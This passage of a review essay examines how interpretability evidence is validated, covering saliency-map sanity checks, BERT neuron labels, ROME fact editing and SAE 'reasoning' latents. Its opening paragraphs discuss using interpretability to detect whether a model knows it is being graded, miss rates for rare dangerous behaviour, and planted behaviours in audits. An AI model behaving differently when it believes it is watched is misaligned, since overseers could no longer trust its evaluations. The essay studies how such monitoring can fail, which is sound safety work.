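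Nobody can measure these error rates directly without an independent way to tell what the model was aware of. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 report using interpretability on such questions, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the tools. They propose validating the tools on similar questions whose answers researchers can check by editing the prompt. SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders gave no improvement on that test. This evidence is indirect, because a tool that fails to predict the effects of edits could still recognise when a model is aware of being graded. But it gives no support for relying on the tools where nobody can check them.

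In the second half of 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, referring to its August 2026 Risk Report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the models' behaviour prompted the change, not a reading of their internals.

Internal readings can support a safety claim in two ways, which need different validation. A worrying reading can prompt an investigation, in which case a moderate rate of false alarms only wastes time. Citing the absence of worrying readings as evidence of safety requires knowing how often the method misses real cases. If one episode in 100,000 involves the dangerous behaviour, a random sample of a million episodes contains about ten examples. Even if the method caught all ten, the 95 percent upper confidence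 bound on its miss rate would be 26 percent. Researchers can create more examples by planting the behaviour, but the auditing results suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect than natural ones, so the miss rate measured on them may be too low.

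## Where has evidence for one question been taken as an answer to the other?

People have taken evidence for one question as an answer to the other when studying saliency maps, the meanings of single neurons, where a network stores facts, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents for reasoning. The evidence was mostly sound, but it answered a narrower question than the one people used it for. The first two cases are older than today's SAEs, and saliency maps and neuron labels are surrogates only in the broad sense of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which treats every explanation as a surrogate. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and blame a whole kind of surrogate for the failure of one badly trained example.

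### Saliency maps that ignored the weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered to a network's classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change with each pixel. Guided Backpropagation calculates the gradient the same way, except that it sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method and reported that it gave "cleaner visualizations" than an earlier one, which is a claim about the pictures rather than the network.

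In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that support one class. Multiplying this map by a Guided Backpropagation map gives a sharper one, called Guided Grad-CAM. They said their maps were "more faithful to the underlying model" and helped users decide how far to trust a network.

A short version of *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares Guided Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation in three ways. People recognised the class a map represented 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with Guided Backpropagation. When shown maps from two networks, they also rated the better network as more reliable by a wider margin with Guided Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the maps and the effect of covering parts of the image was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

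Only the third score compares the maps with the network, and its value, 0.261, is low. The other two measure what people can do with the maps. The two networks in the trust study, VGG-16 and AlexNet, also have different architectures, so their maps can differ even if the maps reflect nothing that either network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient and plain Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation", and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In a second test, the researchers trained networks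 on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If an explanation of medical scans stayed the same after someone shuffled the diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Selvaraju and colleagues therefore claimed too much for Guided Grad-CAM, although their main invention, plain Grad-CAM, passed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. Other researchers made the same mistake. According to Adebayo and colleagues, visual appeal often guided the design of new saliency methods.

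Some researchers then used the randomisation test as the only criterion for keeping or rejecting a method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When they blurred parts of images and measured the change in the network's output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients. They also found two flaws in the test. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the previous map. Second, the test penalises similarity between maps even where a faithful map should stay the same. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

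*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight-randomization check depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good map should depend on the weights. This kind of check can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it does not validate the method, and a failure may have more than one cause.

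Some developers now run the randomisation check on their own methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports how its maps change as each layer is randomised. The tests of SAEs on random networks apply the same idea to a newer surrogate.

### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar mistake in their own work. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They gave it questions from Quora and read the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. These were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Their pilot experiments used this kind of evidence from a single collection of text and "suggested clear, consistent meanings for many neurons".

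On sentences from Wikipedia, however, the same neuron responded most strongly to events with dates. On novels, it responded to people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random selection.

| Sentences shown | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
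|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

Across four text datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The more damaging result is that random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons.

This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within a region therefore tend to be close to each other and share a topic. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly do show what its strongest activations have in common within one collection. Treating that common feature as the neuron's meaning extends a result from the tested conditions to all text, like using the 20-metre drop to predict the 80-metre one.

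In this case the researchers drew the wrong inference but withdrew it before publishing. They found evidence that some directions track a concept across all text, and recommend testing every label on several collections of text. Their annotated sample was small and came from the last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. Researchers now mostly label SAE latents instead of BERT's neurons, but they often still start from the texts that activate a latent most.

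### Editing a fact where it was not stored

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their claim that facts in GPT models "correspond to a localized computation that can be directly edited".

The first example is causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the language model GPT-2 XL answers "Seattle". Causal tracing adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model loses the answer, then restores one internal state at a time from the run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention.

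The second is an editing method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the subject leads to a new answer, such as "Paris". On a test set of false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96 percent of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. Averaged over facts, edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of their understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

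Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact instead of on averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. If edits work because they reach the place where a fact is stored, they should work better where tracing finds a larger effect. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8 percent.

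Part of this is a ceiling effect, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the study also included three other editing procedures and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

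An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact being edited. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two layers, $m_1 + m_2$, and the first layer holds the fact, so $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 0$. Tracing correctly identifies the first layer. Setting $m_1$ to 5 changes the output to 5, but so does setting $m_2$ to 4.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing concerns where the network carries a fact, while editing concerns where best to intervene to change it. They don't reject the tracing results. Meng and colleagues were wrong to treat successful editing as confirmation of a location. They themselves conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit. Meng and colleagues do say that ROME is a research tool, that it edits one fact at a time, and that they had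 not studied other kinds of knowledge.

Editing a model can give misleading evidence about where it represents a concept, even when a control seems to rule this out. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used linear probes to pick 16 heads that seemed to represent it. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while similar edits to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This comparison initially seemed to be strong evidence that the chosen heads represented truthfulness.

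They then trained the edits instead of using fixed vectors. Trained edits at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning without restricting it to particular heads, but trained edits at random heads often did too. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough by themselves, and none of the five had promising probe results. The success of an edit is therefore almost no evidence of location unless equally good edits fail elsewhere. The patching experiments on GPT-2 small, where changing a direction could alter the output although the whole layer seemed to carry no such signal, raise the same doubt. The results at random heads don't show that truthfulness is spread everywhere, because a trained edit may install a new behaviour instead of using an existing one.

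### Latents for reasoning

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues claim to have found SAE latents that are "causally linked to complex reasoning behaviors". They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on one layer of an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The SAE explained 84.2 percent of the variance with an average of 85 latents active, and they call this reliable reconstruction.

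To find the latents, they listed ten words typical of the model's reasoning, like "maybe" and "wait", and scored each latent by how much of its activation fell near them. They read examples for the top 200 and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Then they steered the model with some of these latents. The best one raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, and another lengthened its reasoning by up to 20.5 percent. They also looked for similar latents in SAEs for the model's predecessor, which had no training in reasoning. At most 4 percent of the 46 appeared there, compared with 51 to 60 percent when both the model and the data involved reasoning.

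The word score shows which latents are active near certain words, and the steering shows that adding their directions changes the output. A latent that only promotes the word "wait" could pass both tests, since a model that writes "wait" more often will write for longer and may recheck its answer. The comparison with the earlier model doesn't exclude this, because reasoning training also taught the model to write such words. The gains on the competition are also small in absolute terms, at most four of its 30 problems. The researchers chose nine of the latents by their accuracy on another benchmark, MATH-500, and then reported gains on that same benchmark, so those gains are partly calibration.

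Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the simpler explanation. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 percent of the latents responded. These figures include weak effects and count the result from the strongest of several insertion methods, but in the paper's main results, 23 to 66 percent of the latents responded strongly. In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, 77 of 100 latents responded when the words came from one collection of reasoning texts, and 59 did when they came from another.

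For latents that did not respond, a language model proposed what each might detect and wrote counterexamples. These were texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but should not activate it. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", regardless of what followed.

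Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Suppose every reasoning text contains a fixed cue of strength 1, while the reasoning varies from text to text and spreads a total strength of about 1 over 100 directions, or roughly 0.1 in each. Even if the SAE's dictionary is exactly right, a sparsity penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ reduces every latent by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, but only about 1 percent of the variable part's squared strength survives. This is objective error, because better training would not remove it.

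The test by Ma and colleagues has limits. They chose their latents by a different score, so they did not specifically test the 46. Their standard is also strict, since an adversary gets up to ten rounds to find a few failures. No latent in the paper's main results passes, so it is hard to tell whether the latents are bad or the standard is impossible to meet. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents. Galichin and colleagues themselves drew the inference from words to reasoning. They concede that their comparison between models can produce false positives and false negatives, but believe their main finding holds.

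### Blaming the kind for the example

TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of the equally common features that Korznikov and colleagues planted, but a researcher who had tried only BatchTopK SAEs might have concluded that SAEs can't recover such features. Someone who tried only a low L0 on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data could have made the same mistake.

The claim that a kind of surrogate cannot represent the network is about class error, but a test of one trained surrogate measures the sum of computing, objective and class error. Researchers therefore have to rule out several other explanations before they can count a negative result against the whole kind.

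| Other explanation | What the researchers should report |
|---|---|
| The code is wrong | Tests with known answers, including one run that recovers planted features |
| Training stopped too early or got stuck | The loss and the disappointing score after longer training and from several starts |
| The settings were wrong | Results for a range of sparsity levels and sizes, and for more than one design |
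| The training data did not suit the use | Results for a surrogate trained on data like those in the use |
| The activations lack the information | The score of a supervised classifier on the same activations |
| No surrogate could pass the test | At least one example that passes |
| The information is spread over several latents | Results for groups of latents as well as single ones |

Recent negative results meet some of these requirements. The Google DeepMind study of harmful requests comes closest, since the team retrained its SAEs on chats and showed with a linear probe that the information was there. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared SAEs with strong ordinary probes. Ma and colleagues, like AxBench, used SAEs that others had trained, so either a poor training run or a poor method could explain their results. These studies still support the narrower conclusion that the SAEs people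 use did worse than simpler methods on particular tasks or failed a particular test. Chanin concludes from several of them that the usual quality scores overstate how useful SAEs are.

The studies mostly keep to such conclusions, and the broader one appears more in the debate around them. *Position* (2025), an essay in favour of SAEs, describes critics who cite these results against SAE research in general. It answers that the failures concern acting on known concepts, while SAEs are useful for discovering unknown ones. That distinction is reasonable, but the claim about discovery needs its own validation. In the later auditing tests, where an agent had to discover a hidden behaviour, SAEs gave little help.

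*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) defends SAEs differently. It argues that networks arrange some concepts along curves or surfaces, and that several latents together cover each one. This would help explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents. Steering with one latent would also fail. On a circle of radius 1, moving a quarter of the way round from $(1, 0)$ should lead to $(0, 1)$, but adding the direction $(0, 1)$ leads to $(1, 1)$, which is off the circle. If this is right, an SAE may represent the network well even though its single latents mean little, but this would not justify the common practice of labelling and steering latents one at a time.

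There is also theoretical evidence of a problem that better training can't fix. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives an exact solution for a simplified SAE and shows that it generally does not recover the true features. In one example, features with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest looks like the strongest. But the result depends on the theory's assumptions, and recovery is sometimes possible, as TopK's success with planted directions shows.

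### What each kind of evidence supports

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify some common claims. Each claim holds only for the inputs and the original network that the researchers tested.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The code does what its designers specified." | It passes tests with known answers. |
| "Training has converged for this quantity." | The quantity stays stable with longer training and from several starts, and no run reaches a clearly lower loss. |
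| "The surrogate reconstructs activations of this kind." | The error is low on data that played no part in training or in choosing settings. |
| "This latent is active on texts about X." | It is active on most texts about X and few others, in several collections. |
| "This latent tracks X, not the words that go with X." | It also stays off when those words appear without X, and stays on when a paraphrase removes them. |
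| "Changing this component changes X." | The edit changes X more than the same edit at random components does, and the researchers report its side effects. |
| "The network keeps X here and not elsewhere." | Interventions here have the predicted effect, and equally well-trained ones elsewhere do not. |
| "The surrogate takes the same steps as the network." | It predicts the effects of changing intermediate steps, on new kinds of input, where named rival explanations predict something else. |
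| "These surrogates are worse than method M for this use." | Both get a fair trial on the inputs and costs of that use. |
| "This kind of surrogate cannot represent X." | A proof, or a direct test of the best possible surrogate of that kind. |
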